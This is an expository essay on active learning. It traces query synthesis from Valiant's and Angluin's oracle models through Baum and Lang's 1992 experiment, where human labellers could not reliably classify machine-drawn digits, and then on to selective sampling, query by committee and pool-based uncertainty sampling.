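# Machine-invented questions that human labellers cannot answer

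## Learning by asking for labels: the basic ideas

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it learns from and asks an annotator, usually a person, to classify them. The purpose is to save human labour. Speech recognisers, for example, learn from recordings that trained linguists have annotated. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual sounds can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. A program that can learn from fewer annotated minutes by choosing them well would save many hours of work.

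Most active learners pick their questions from a stock of real data. In the alternative, query synthesis, the program builds the example it asks about. A program that is learning to read digits could draw an image that nobody ever wrote and ask a person which digit it shows. This freedom can in theory help a great deal, but in an early experiment, in 1992, human labellers could not reliably classify the digits that the program had drawn.

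A program that learns to read handwritten digits can illustrate the basic terms. Each scanned image is an *instance*, and the digit it shows is its *label*. A *concept* is the rule the program has to learn, in the simplest case a yes-or-no property such as "is a 7". The *oracle*, or labeller, is whoever or whatever answers the program's questions. Early theory assumed the oracle was always right, as the word suggests, but an oracle may be a hired person, a laboratory experiment or another program, all of which can be wrong.

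The space of possible instances contains everything that could be put to the oracle. Even on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares, each black or white, there are 2^256 possible images, a number with 78 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The *input distribution* describes how often each instance actually turns up. For scanned post, almost all the images come from a tiny part of that space. The *decision boundary* is the surface in the space where the label changes, for example from 1 to 7. The person has a decision boundary where her answers change, and the program has its own at every stage of its training. Learning means moving the program's boundary to match hers.

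### Valiant's oracle and Angluin's queries

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced the model that most later theory builds on. His learner gets information from two routines, EXAMPLES and ORACLE. EXAMPLES returns a positive instance of the concept, drawn at random according to how often each occurs in nature. ORACLE takes any instance the learner submits and returns yes or no. The learner succeeds if, in a reasonable number of steps, it very probably finds a rule that is very nearly right. Valiant defines both conditions with a single number, h. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the rule must miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive instances that occur in nature and never accept a negative one. If h is 100, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that misses at most 1%. This theory is now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

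One of Valiant's algorithms uses the oracle to learn a concept that consists of alternative conditions, such as "A and B, or else C and D and E". The algorithm starts with the description of a real positive example and removes one feature at a time, querying the oracle each time about whether the remaining description still guarantees a positive. If it doesn't, the algorithm puts the feature back. Once the algorithm has tried every feature, those that remain form one of the conditions, with no superfluous features. For t features and d conditions, the whole procedure takes at most d × t questions, each about a description that the program made by editing a real one.

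Valiant thought a human expert might play the oracle, but he did not remark on a tension in the model. His criterion of success counts only natural inputs. Two people who share a concept need to agree about those but may differ about everything else, and he even suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. Yet ORACLE has to answer yes or no about any input, including those for which, on Valiant's own account of what a concept is, there may be no correct answer.

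In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) sorted the possible questions into types, of which two matter most. In a *membership query*, the learner presents a single instance and asks whether it falls under the concept. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole rule and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the oracle must give a counterexample. In her poker example, the concept is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. For a membership query, the learner might ask whether a hand with a pair of twos beats a hand with a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. For an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The answer is again no, and the same two hands serve as a counterexample.

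Angluin recognised that equivalence queries are hard for a human expert to answer, and she showed that random testing can replace them. The program checks its rule against labelled examples drawn from the distribution and treats any mismatch as the counterexample. Membership queries are then the natural questions to put to a person, and the standard assumption is that the oracle can correctly label any point.

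The assumption is harmless for poker because the rules settle every pair of hands, including pairs that will never be dealt, but handwriting has no such rules. Angluin had a narrower practical concern. She observed that if the instances are X-rays of possible tumours, it may be hard for a program to produce a complete simulated X-ray with just the features it needs to ask about. She also expected errors in the answers to every type of query, whether from chance or from some consistent ignorance or bias, but the paper's proofs assume correct answers.

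### Ten questions instead of a thousand

The advantage of asking for labels is clearest when the concept is a simple threshold. Suppose the instances are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 0 below an unknown threshold and 1 at or above it. The program has to locate the threshold to within 0.001, so that it misclassifies at most one instance in a thousand.

Suppose first that the learner sees random labelled examples and takes the smallest number labelled 1 as its estimate. The estimate is too far off only if no example fell in the stretch of length 0.001 just above the true threshold. With n examples, the chance of that is 0.999^n, which is 37% for 1,000 examples and about 5% for 3,000. A better estimate needs fewer examples, but the number required is of the same order of magnitude. Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random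 and Chosen Examples*, proved that a learner using only random examples needs at least (1/(2ε)) ln(1/δ) of them, where ε is the error and δ the permitted failure rate, even if it knows that the distribution is smooth. For an error of 0.001 and a failure rate of 5%, that is about 1,500 examples.

If the program can choose its own examples, it first asks for the label of 0.5, learns which half contains the threshold, then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers bring it below 0.001, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ten more would bring it below a millionth, while random sampling would need on the order of a million examples. In the usual notation, the number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). This exponential saving made active learning attractive to theorists. Here is the search for a threshold at 0.3.

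| Question | Point asked about | Answer | Interval left | Distance of the point from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | 0 | 0.2813 to 0.3125 | 0.0188 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | 0 | 0.2969 to 0.3125 | 0.0031 |
| 7 | 0.3047 | 1 | 0.2969 to 0.3047 | 0.0047 |
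| 8 | 0.3008 | 1 | 0.2969 to 0.3008 | 0.0008 |
| 9 | 0.2988 | 0 | 0.2988 to 0.3008 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.2998 | 0 | 0.2998 to 0.3008 | 0.0002 |

The last column matters most for human labellers. Question k lies at most 2^−k from the threshold, so the final questions fall within about 0.001 of it. Informative questions tend to fall near the boundary in other problems too, because the program can already predict the answers to questions far from it.

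A human labeller might be unable to tell the two classes apart reliably within 0.02 of the boundary. About 40 of 1,000 random examples would fall in that band, but seven of the ten questions in the table do. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) notes that the most informative examples are typically also the most prone to noise, and that a small amount of maliciously placed noise can ruin the halving search. A wrong answer to question 1 would permanently discard the half containing the boundary, and the search would end near 0.5. People seldom make mistakes on a case that clear. Their likelier mistakes do limited harm on a line, because a wrong answer about a point 0.01 from the boundary shifts the estimate by only about 0.01. The search still ends somewhere inside the doubtful band, but the estimate is not reliably accurate to 0.001, which was the reason for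 asking ten questions instead of five.

The saving on a line can disappear in two dimensions if the program can ask only about real instances. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) gives an example in which the instances lie on a circle and the concept is one side of a straight line. The line may cut off a single point, and the program may have to ask about every point to find out which. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026), letting the program invent points off the circle restores the logarithmic count here. For some concepts, then, invented questions achieve a saving that no selection of real ones can, and this is the best theoretical reason for wanting them.

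For some concepts, inventing questions does not help. If the label is 1 only inside some short interval and 0 on both sides of it, every answer is 0 until a question happens to land inside the interval, so the halving search has no basis for choosing a half. Wang and Dughmi show that the number of questions then goes back up to the order of 1/ε.

The program also needs some real data. In the table, it ends with an interval less than 0.001 wide, which is negligible if instances are spread evenly but a serious problem if most of them fall inside it. Wang and Dughmi therefore give their learner a supply of unlabelled instances and count only the labels. If we also count random examples and assume nothing about the distribution, the advantage of constructing queries disappears. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite Eisenberg and Rivest for the result that constructed queries cannot reduce the number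 of examples PAC learning requires. Eisenberg and Rivest also obtained a logarithmic figure for chosen examples, but it depends on a smooth distribution.

### Unrecognisable, borderline and implausible questions

A program that can ask about any point in the space of images may choose one that isn't a picture of anything, a problem that doesn't arise when the points are numbers between 0 and 1. Questions about arbitrary points can be hard for a person to answer in different ways.

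An *unrecognisable* query, such as a square of grey static with the question "which digit is this?", shows nothing that the labels apply to. A *borderline* query lies between classes. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a digit that some people may read as a 3 and others as a 5. An *implausible* query is clear but would hardly ever occur, such as a neat 7 assembled from tiny triangles. Anyone can label it, but a program that sorts post will learn almost nothing from the answer. Dasgupta set synthetic queries aside because of two of these difficulties: they can be "bewildering for a human to classify", and they may teach the program little about the cases it will meet because they do not come from the data distribution.

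Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, draw a similar division for testing neural networks, using the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. A picture that is not an ultrasound image is invalid input, and the program should refuse to answer. An ultrasound image that does not contain enough information to decide is truly ambiguous, which they define as more than one class having a probability above zero given the image. An ultrasound image showing an implant is out-of-distribution because implants are scarce in the training data, but a human expert can label it easily. The implant example shows that not all unusual instances are like the triangles. Asking about an unusual instance wastes a question only if the program will not encounter similar ones again, and some patients do have implants, so this label is worth having.

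They advise that an active learner give ambiguous inputs the lowest priority or leave them out, since no amount of further data removes the uncertainty. This advice can be reconciled with the halving search, which goes straight to the boundary, by distinguishing the program's boundary from the person's. Early in training, the program's boundary is in the wrong place, and many instances near it make excellent questions because the program is unsure how to classify them but a person finds them obvious. As the program improves, its boundary closes in on the region where people hesitate, and the supply of such questions runs out.

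With real data, a classifier's uncertainty can differ greatly from people's. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 images about which a classifier was least certain, from a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, and judged only 18 of them to be even potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were not proper digits, and some were ordinary digits that the classifier handled badly. Wei and colleagues generated images on the decision boundaries of neural networks and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. More than half of the images divided opinion to some degree. Yet for one of the networks, the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement over it was only 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 only after they had trained the network further on the human answers. People and classifiers may also place the boundary between two categories differently. *Probing Human-Machine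 Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) describes an experiment with images that change gradually from a duck to a rabbit, in which classifiers generally switched more abruptly than people did. A change that settles the answer for a classifier can therefore leave a person still unsure.

One question can be hard in several of these ways at once. The pixel-by-pixel average of a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 6 lies midway between two classes, is something nobody would ever write, and may well look like neither digit. It is not always possible to tell from the answers alone which difficulty the labellers faced. Wei and colleagues required their participants to name a digit from 0 to 9 for every image, so a person who saw only a smudge still had to pick one. A split vote can therefore mean either that the image was a smudge or that it looked equally like a 3 and a 5.

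## Query synthesis for neural networks and its failure with people, 1990 to 1992

The halving search uses queries to save labels, but around 1990 Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, took them up to save computing time. Theorists had recently shown that training even a tiny neural network from examples alone is intractable in the worst case, and Baum found that a program could avoid this problem if it could also ask questions.

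These networks consist of threshold units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, the points where the total equals the threshold form a straight line, and the unit outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. In a two-layer network, several "hidden" units receive the same input and an output unit combines their results. Each hidden unit makes one flat cut through the space of inputs, and several cuts together can mark off regions that no single cut could.

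The usual training method, backpropagation, starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments to all of them to reduce the error on the training examples. When the network gets an example wrong, it is hard to tell which hidden unit caused the error, and training can end at poor weights that no small adjustment improves. *A Proposal for More Powerful Learning Algorithms* draws a pessimistic conclusion from two 1988 proofs, one by Judd and one by Blum and Rivest, that finding weights to fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Blum and Rivest's proof applies even to networks with only two hidden units. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

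The proofs concern a network of fixed size that learns from whatever examples it receives. The *Proposal* would let the learner add units as it goes, and Baum's query algorithms also let it ask about inputs it chooses. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm That Learns Two Hidden Unit Nets* (Baum, 1990) combines examples with membership queries to learn networks with two hidden units. It also gives a version without queries, but that version works only if every input x is exactly as likely as its opposite, −x. For images with white pixels coded as −1 and black ones as +1, every digit would have to appear as often as its photographic negative. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (Baum, 1990) describes a more powerful query algorithm that can handle four hidden units.

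Baum's fullest treatment of the method is *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), which proves that it works in polynomial time for networks of up to four hidden units. He wrote, "Queries appear to be available in practice for most problems of interest", and gave the example of asking a human expert. The method's practical appeal therefore rested partly on his expectation that people would serve as oracles.

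### Finding a hidden unit by halving

In 1990 Baum and his colleague Kevin Lang tried the method out in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. They assumed that the oracle's answers come from an unknown "target" network, which the program has to copy. The program picks one positive and one negative training example. The target network gives them different outputs, so at least one of its hidden units must respond differently to them, and that unit's plane must cross the straight line between them. The program finds the crossing with the halving search, asking the oracle to label the midpoint and continuing in the half whose ends have different labels.

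It takes n points to fix a plane in n dimensions, so the program moves the first point slightly in some direction, searches for the plane again from there, and repeats until it has n − 1 more. Each point supplies one linear equation in the unit's weights, and solving the n equations gives the weights. Baum also devised a check that all the points lie on the same plane.

Suppose there are two inputs, the hidden line is 2x + y = 2, and the program starts from a positive example at (1, 1) and a negative one at (0, 0). The answer for (0.5, 0.5) is negative, for (0.75, 0.75) positive and for (0.625, 0.625) negative, and the search closes in on (0.667, 0.667). The program then moves 0.1 to the right and searches up and down until it reaches (0.767, 0.467). The line through these two points falls by 2 for every 1 it moves to the right, as the hidden line does. But an error in one of two neighbouring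 points tilts the whole line. If wrong answers had put the second point at a height of 0.517 instead of 0.467, the line would fall by only 1.5.

The program repeats the procedure with other pairs of examples to find more hidden units. Finding the output weights is easier. The program passes the training examples through the hidden units and computes the weights by linear programming, which can be done in polynomial time.

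The search can keep finding some hidden units and never find others, because several planes may pass between the same two examples. Baum proved that the program can always find enough hidden units if the network has four or fewer. For larger networks, an adversary can choose a target and an input distribution that defeat the method, even if the program searches between every pair of training examples. Baum and Lang therefore ran experiments to see how the method performs on average.

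### Results with a program as the oracle

The first experiments used randomly generated target networks. On a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, backpropagation reached 97% accuracy in less than a day. On two larger targets, one with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units and one with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, it had settled after 150 hours of computing on weights that fitted only about 90% of the training data. Query learning took 1.5 hours to learn either target to 99% accuracy. It also worked on a target with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units. In each of five trials, searching between 10,000 pairs of examples found at least 197 of the 200 planes, and the resulting network was right on at least 98% of new inputs.

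In all of Baum and Lang's experiments, a program answered every question. Their comparison with backpropagation is in hours of computing and omits the number of questions, which is reasonable when answers take almost no effort to get. But if locating a point takes ten questions, a plane in 200 dimensions takes 2,000, and 197 planes take nearly 400,000. A person answering one question every five seconds would need about 550 hours.

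The program also had an answer for every point, because Baum and Lang had supplied one. The clearest example is their experiment on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The halving search queries points between two strings, such as one whose first bit is 0.5, where ordinary parity is undefined. Baum and Lang therefore extended the definition with a target network of 200 parallel planes, placed where the inputs add up to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 199.5. In effect, the oracle rounded the sum of the inputs to the nearest whole number and reported whether it was odd. An input with a sum of 100.3 was labelled even, because 100.3 rounds to 100.

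With this definition, the program learned 200-bit parity to 99.7% accuracy in 30 minutes, although a search of 30,000 pairs had found only 46 of the 200 planes. The missing planes hardly affected accuracy because the program had found the ones in the middle. The number of 1s in 200 random bits averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, and 46 planes centred on 100 cover totals from about 77 to 123. Very few random strings fall outside that range. The extended definition did no harm either, because it agrees with ordinary parity on every real string of bits. It also gave consistent answers for every other input, whereas a human oracle has no such definition to apply when an input is halfway between two digits.

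Baum and Lang also tried the two-spirals problem, whose target was not a threshold network. The program has to tell apart two interlocking spirals of points in a square. The boundary is curved, so each hidden unit can only be a tangent to it, and there are infinitely many tangents. The plain method built networks of 90 to 160 hidden units that made 70 to 136 errors on 576 test points. An improved version searched first between examples that no existing unit separated, and then around the examples that the network still got wrong. It averaged 54 hidden units and 29 errors, or about 5%. Ten backpropagation networks with 60 hidden units made between 80 and 125 errors, and none learned all 194 training points. Here too, Baum and Lang had assigned every point in the square to one spiral or the other before the program asked about any.

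They concluded that methods such as query learning were "essential to the future of connectionism", the approach to AI based on neural networks. That prediction did not come true, since backpropagation became the standard way to train far larger networks. In 1992, Freund and colleagues already thought the general relevance of such results was unclear, because each query algorithm worked for only one class of concepts.

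### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 1992 the same two researchers, Lang and Baum, had a person answer the queries instead of a program, and published the results as *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, a master's thesis from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes the experiment in some detail and quotes from the original paper. The learning program received one image of each of two handwritten digits, for example a 4 and a 7, and had to produce a single plane separating the two classes. Lang and Baum then tested the plane on other images of the same digits.

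Lang and Baum built an interface in which the test subject moved through the space of images with the mouse and clicked on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". The subject did the whole halving search by eye, and each click gave the program a boundary point. A direct implementation would have shown one image after another and had the subject type a label for each, which Lang and Baum expected to produce many errors. It would also have required much more work, since the 256 points needed for a plane on a 16 by 16 grid would take 2,560 typed labels at ten questions a point.

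Lang and Baum compared the result with five other ways of choosing a classifier. Backpropagation, the perceptron (a simple training rule for a single threshold unit) and the simplex method (a form of linear programming) learned from additional labelled images. The other two were baselines that used only the two starting images. One used the plane that bisects the line between those images at right angles, and the other used a randomly oriented plane through the line's midpoint.

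The method that relied on the person did worse than all three methods that learned from additional images. It also lost by a significant margin to the right-angled plane, which requires no questions and assigns each new image to whichever of the two starting images it resembles more closely, pixel by pixel. It beat only the random plane. Bary reports the ranking without error rates. The subject's clicks were evidently better than a random choice of direction, but the program would have done better to ignore them and use the right-angled plane, its default.

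The ranking also shows that the query method missed a better plane for separating handwritten 4s from 7s. The perceptron and the simplex method each produce a single plane too, and theirs were better. The query method's result therefore can't be explained by the limits of a single plane alone, which even a perfectly accurate oracle couldn't have overcome.

The human oracle may not have been the only cause. Lang and Baum had also changed the task since the 1990 experiments, and handwriting does not come from a threshold network. The cleanest test would have been to run the same algorithm on the same digits with a program answering, but Bary describes no such run. Lang and Baum blamed the question because, in Bary's summary, they thought finding the boundary pattern was beyond human competence.

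The algorithm's arithmetic makes this plausible. In the example with two inputs, the program learned the slope of the line by moving 0.1 to the right and measuring how far the boundary had shifted. With an image, the same step means changing the darkness of a few pixels in a picture already on the boundary between a 4 and a 7, then finding the boundary again. The shift the program needs to measure is likely to be much smaller than the range over which the person hesitates, so small differences in where the person clicks each time would hide it.

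### Halfway between a 5 and a 7

The images caused another difficulty. To a program, an image is a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel, and the midpoint of two images is the average of their lists. The five-by-seven grids below show a 5, a 7 and their average. A # is a black cell, a + is a half-dark cell and a dot is a white cell.

```
  5         7        average

#####     #####      #####
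#....     ....#      +...+
####.     ...#.      +++#.
....#     ..#..      ..+.+
....#     .#...      .+..+
#...#     .#...      ++..+
.###.     .#...      .#++.
```

The seven cells that are black in both digits stay black, and five of them form the bar along the top. The fourteen cells that are black in only one digit turn grey, so the image looks like a pale 5 and a pale 7 on top of each other. Adjusting the contrast cannot turn this into a proper digit. If the grey cells become black, both digits appear in full and overlap, and if they become white, only the top bar and two stray cells remain.

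Real handwriting almost never looks like this. A pen leaves strokes of fairly even darkness, with grey mostly at the edges, but in the average whole strokes are grey. This happens even with two images of the same digit. If one of two identical 7s is shifted two cells to the right, their average has two pale stems. The straight line between two real images usually leaves the set of real images almost at once, because strokes in handwriting move, bend and change length, while averaging changes only how dark they are.

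A quarter of the way from the 5 to the 7, the strokes that belong only to the 5 are at 75% darkness and those that belong only to the 7 are at 25%. Most people would presumably call this a 5 with something faint behind it. Closer to the middle, the labeller has to judge which of two superimposed figures is darker. When people disagree about real handwriting, they are unsure about the shape of a stroke, and labels that settle this could help a program that reads post. Even perfectly consistent labels for the blended images would teach the program mainly about contrast.

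The halving search also produces these images from its first question. That question was easy to answer when the search was for a numerical threshold, but between images of two digits it is their exact average, which is probably about as hard to label as any image that follows.

### Meaningless images or borderline ones

Later accounts of the experiment differ. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical query showed something like a "random-looking blur" midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people gave very inconsistent answers. They add that psychologists find such inconsistency normal when people have to say exactly where a concept ends. Settles instead emphasises that many of the images contained no recognisable symbols, only artificial hybrid characters. Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial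 Active Learning*, reprint a picture of the 1992 images and say only that they were sometimes unrecognisable.

Descriptions of the task also vary. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) says the task was to tell all ten digits apart, whereas Bary says the program separated two at a time. Settles describes a neural network and Bary a single separating plane, but these accounts are compatible because a single threshold unit is the smallest possible neural network.

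The accounts of what people actually did are harder to reconcile. Angluin and colleagues describe people answering membership queries, and Settles gives the impression that they labelled one strange picture after another. In the passage that Bary quotes, the subject scans through images and chooses one. According to that passage, Lang and Baum avoided typed labels because they expected them to be unreliable. Bary's version deserves more weight because she quotes the original. If it is right, the inconsistency was in where people placed the boundary, and the experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests about how people label single invented images.

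The quoted passage also contains the phrase "the test subject", and Bary does not say how many subjects there were. With only a few people, the effect of bad images is hard to separate from that of a careless labeller. Much later, Wei and colleagues recruited 400 participants to identify synthetic digits and excluded 154 of them because of their answers on check trials.

The remedy depends on whether the images were unrecognisable or borderline. If people could not see a digit at all, a program that drew better digits might solve the problem. If they saw a figure that was equally a 5 and a 7, better drawing would only make the figure sharper, and it would still have no correct label. The accounts may be describing the same pictures, since an average like the one above is both borderline and a tangle. The images are borderline because the algorithm searches for the boundary, but they are tangled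 because it gets there in a straight line through pixel space. A program that moved strokes instead of fading them would avoid the tangle but still produce figures on which people disagree.

According to Bary, the experiment led many researchers to conclude that membership queries are useless in practice, which she considers unjustified. Her main objection is that scanning through images to find the boundary between two digits is unintuitive, and that it is easy to think of questions that would suit people better. She also objects that Lang and Baum's program never drew additional labelled examples, although the theory allows a learner to use both examples and queries. This second objection is fair, but it is a weak defence of the queries. More examples would surely have improved the result, as they did for the perceptron, but the right-angled plane beat the query method with no more examples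 than it had. Her first objection is stronger. Lang and Baum tested only questions about points on the boundary between two classes, and only one way of making the images, so their result is weak evidence about a program that asks about cases that are clear to a person but that the program is unsure of.

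## Asking about real examples instead, from 1989

A program that asks only about digits people actually wrote will never show its labeller the average of a 5 and a 7. Such a program can use stream-based selective sampling, where it sees real instances one at a time and decides whether to ask for each one's label, or pool-based sampling, where it ranks a stored collection and asks about the instances that look most useful. Selective sampling appeared in 1989, three years before Lang and Baum's experiment, so Settles can't be right that researchers proposed both methods to address the trouble the pair had with their invented digits. The original papers show that researchers mostly had other motives for the later methods too.

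### Ask or discard

*Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, by Atlas, Cohn and colleagues, introduced the method, and *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) described it more fully. In Valiant's model, a call to EXAMPLES yields an instance already known to be positive. Cohn and colleagues separated drawing an instance from finding out its label, because the two steps can take very different amounts of work. Speech recordings, for example, are plentiful but laborious to label. A program can therefore look at a great many instances and request labels for only a few.

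The program decides which labels to request by tracking what is still uncertain. Its *version space* is the set of rules it could learn that agree with every label so far. Its *region of uncertainty* is the set of instances on which at least two rules in the version space disagree. Outside that region, all the rules in the version space give the same answer, so a label there would add no information, provided the labels are correct and one of the rules is the true one.

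In the earlier example of a threshold between 0 and 1, suppose the program has been given the label 0 for 0.2 and the label 1 for 0.6. The version space now consists of the thresholds between those two points. The next real instance is 0.8. Every remaining threshold labels it 1, so the program discards it without requesting a label. Then 0.35 arrives. A threshold of 0.3 would label it 1 and a threshold of 0.5 would label it 0, so the program requests its label. If the answer is 1, that rules out all thresholds above 0.35, and the region of uncertainty shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.35.

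The halving search would have asked about 0.4, the exact middle of the region. Selective sampling can only ask about instances that arrive in the stream, so it divides the region less evenly, but every label still eliminates some of the remaining rules. As the region shrinks, the program has to examine more instances to find one worth asking about. If the instances are evenly spread, 40% of them fell inside the region before the question and 15% after it. By the time the region holds 1% of instances, the program examines about 100 for every label it requests.

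A neural network has too many possible weight settings for a program to list the version space. A simpler method is to ask about points where a single trained network is uncertain, for example where its output lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but this can miss a whole part of the concept. Cohn and colleagues give an example in which the concept is a pair of triangles and the first random sample happens to contain no point from the right-hand one. The network then confidently classifies that area as outside the concept, and after ten rounds the program has still not asked about that side.

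The solution was to train two networks on the same labels, with random unlabelled instances added as a background. One network learns to classify the background as negative, so it accepts as few instances as the labels allow. The other learns to classify the background as positive, so it accepts as many as they allow. The background's influence weakens as a network comes to fit the real labels, so that it never outweighs them. The program requests a label for an instance if the two networks disagree about it and otherwise discards it.

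On an artificial problem with 25 inputs, selective sampling came close to the exponential saving expected in theory. The curves that Cohn and colleagues fitted to their results give an error of about 4% after 150 labels, against 13% for random examples. The gain was smaller on a practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power system is secure or risks overload. With 2,500 labels, selective sampling cut the error from 4.82% to 4.21%. Cohn and colleagues also noted that if the network is large, almost every instance may stay in the region of uncertainty until the program has practically learned the concept, and by then the filter is no longer needed.

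No human had to label anything in these experiments. A program can work out whether a power system is secure by solving a set of equations, which is slow but possible for any combination of loads. Atlas and colleagues cite this as a reason why the problem suited their method. Invented questions would have been just as answerable, and Jenq-Neng Hwang and colleagues did invent them for the same problem, by inverting a trained network to find inputs for which its output was uncertain. Cohn and colleagues called the results impressive and did not object to made-up instances as such. They write that if the input distribution is known, the program can create points inside the region of uncertainty. They recommended filtering real instances for the more usual case, in which the distribution is unknown and a guess at it might be wrong.

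### A committee of two

An instance is in the region of uncertainty even if only one surviving rule in a thousand disagrees with the rest, and asking about it will probably eliminate almost none of the rules. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a more selective filter in *Query by Committee*. The program picks several rules at random from the version space and asks about an instance that divides them evenly.

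In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed the smallest possible committee, of two members. For each instance that arrives, the program draws two random rules from the version space and asks for the label only if they disagree. If a fraction p of the surviving rules give the label 1, the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an instance that splits the rules evenly and about 2% for one that splits them 99 to 1, so the program mostly asks about instances whose labels will eliminate a substantial share of the rules whatever the answer.

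The committee also lets the program judge its accuracy without asking anyone. Freund and colleagues assume that nature picked the true rule at random from a known distribution, so as far as the program can tell, the true rule is another random member of the version space. Two random members therefore disagree with each other as often, on average, as one of them disagrees with the truth, and a long wait between questions is a sign that the error is small. The program stops after rejecting (1/ε) ln(π²(n + 1)²/3δ) instances in a row, where ε is the tolerated error, δ the permitted failure rate and n the number of questions so far. For an error of 1%, a failure rate of 5% and 20 questions, that is about 1,030 instances.

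Freund and colleagues proved that if each question yields at least some fixed amount of information on average, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. They showed that this condition holds for single threshold units, among other concepts. For these concepts, a learner could get the label savings of a halving search while asking only about real instances.

An earlier paper from 1992, *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, argued for using real instances because a program that constructs its own questions can easily stop reflecting the input distribution. This initial reason was unrelated to what people can recognise. Suppose that instances come in two equally common kinds, each with its own threshold between 0 and 1. The program could spend ten questions halving the interval for the first kind. Each would be as informative as a yes-or-no question can be, since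 it would eliminate half of the surviving rules. But the program would have learned nothing about the second threshold, and if it predicted with a random surviving rule, it would still get about 17% of all instances wrong. Five questions on each kind would have reduced the error to about 1%. With a stream of real instances, the program cannot neglect the second kind for long, because half of the instances are of that kind.

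This is a good argument for looking at real data, but a weaker one for asking only about real data. A program could have counted how often each kind occurs, used the counts to divide its ten questions sensibly, and still made up every question. Wang and Dughmi's learner similarly has a supply of unlabelled instances but asks about points of its own choosing.

Seung and colleagues saw filtering as a drawback of their own method. As the program improves, it has to wait longer for an instance that divides the committee, and the waiting time is inversely proportional to the error. They wrote that algorithms that construct their questions directly might be superior in this respect.

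### Ranking a stored collection

Many organisations already have their unlabelled data in a database, so a program need not wait for instances to arrive. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, described the loop that became the standard form of pool-based sampling:

1. Train a first classifier.
2. Use it to score every unlabelled text in the collection.
3. Ask the labeller about the few texts whose class is least certain.
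4. Retrain on all the labels so far and return to step 2, for as long as the labeller is willing.

Lewis and Gale called this uncertainty sampling. Their classifier estimated the probability that a text belonged to a category, and the least certain texts were those closest to 0.5. In each round they took the two texts just above 0.5 and the two just below, partly to avoid asking about four copies of the same text. They knew that a single classifier underestimates its own uncertainty, as the two triangles show. But query by committee assumes error-free labels, a perfect rule and a way of drawing rules at random from the version space, and they thought all three assumptions were problematic for real tasks.

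Lewis and Gale tested the method on the titles of 371,454 stories from the Associated Press newswire, setting aside 51,991 of them as a test set. The program had to recognise ten categories. The most common covered about one title in 200, and the rarest about one in 1,500. Random sampling fails here mainly because the categories are so rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no members. Lewis and Gale therefore gave the program three members of each category to start with, then ran 249 rounds of four labels each, for a total of 999 labels. They compared uncertainty sampling with relevance sampling, in which the program selects the texts it rates most likely to be members. The table gives results for half of the categories. The scores combine the share of members that the classifier found with the share of its selections that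 were right, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Category | 10 labels, mostly random | 999 labels, likeliest members | 999 labels, least certain | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nielsens | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| burma | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| bonds | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| quayle | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| tickertalk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

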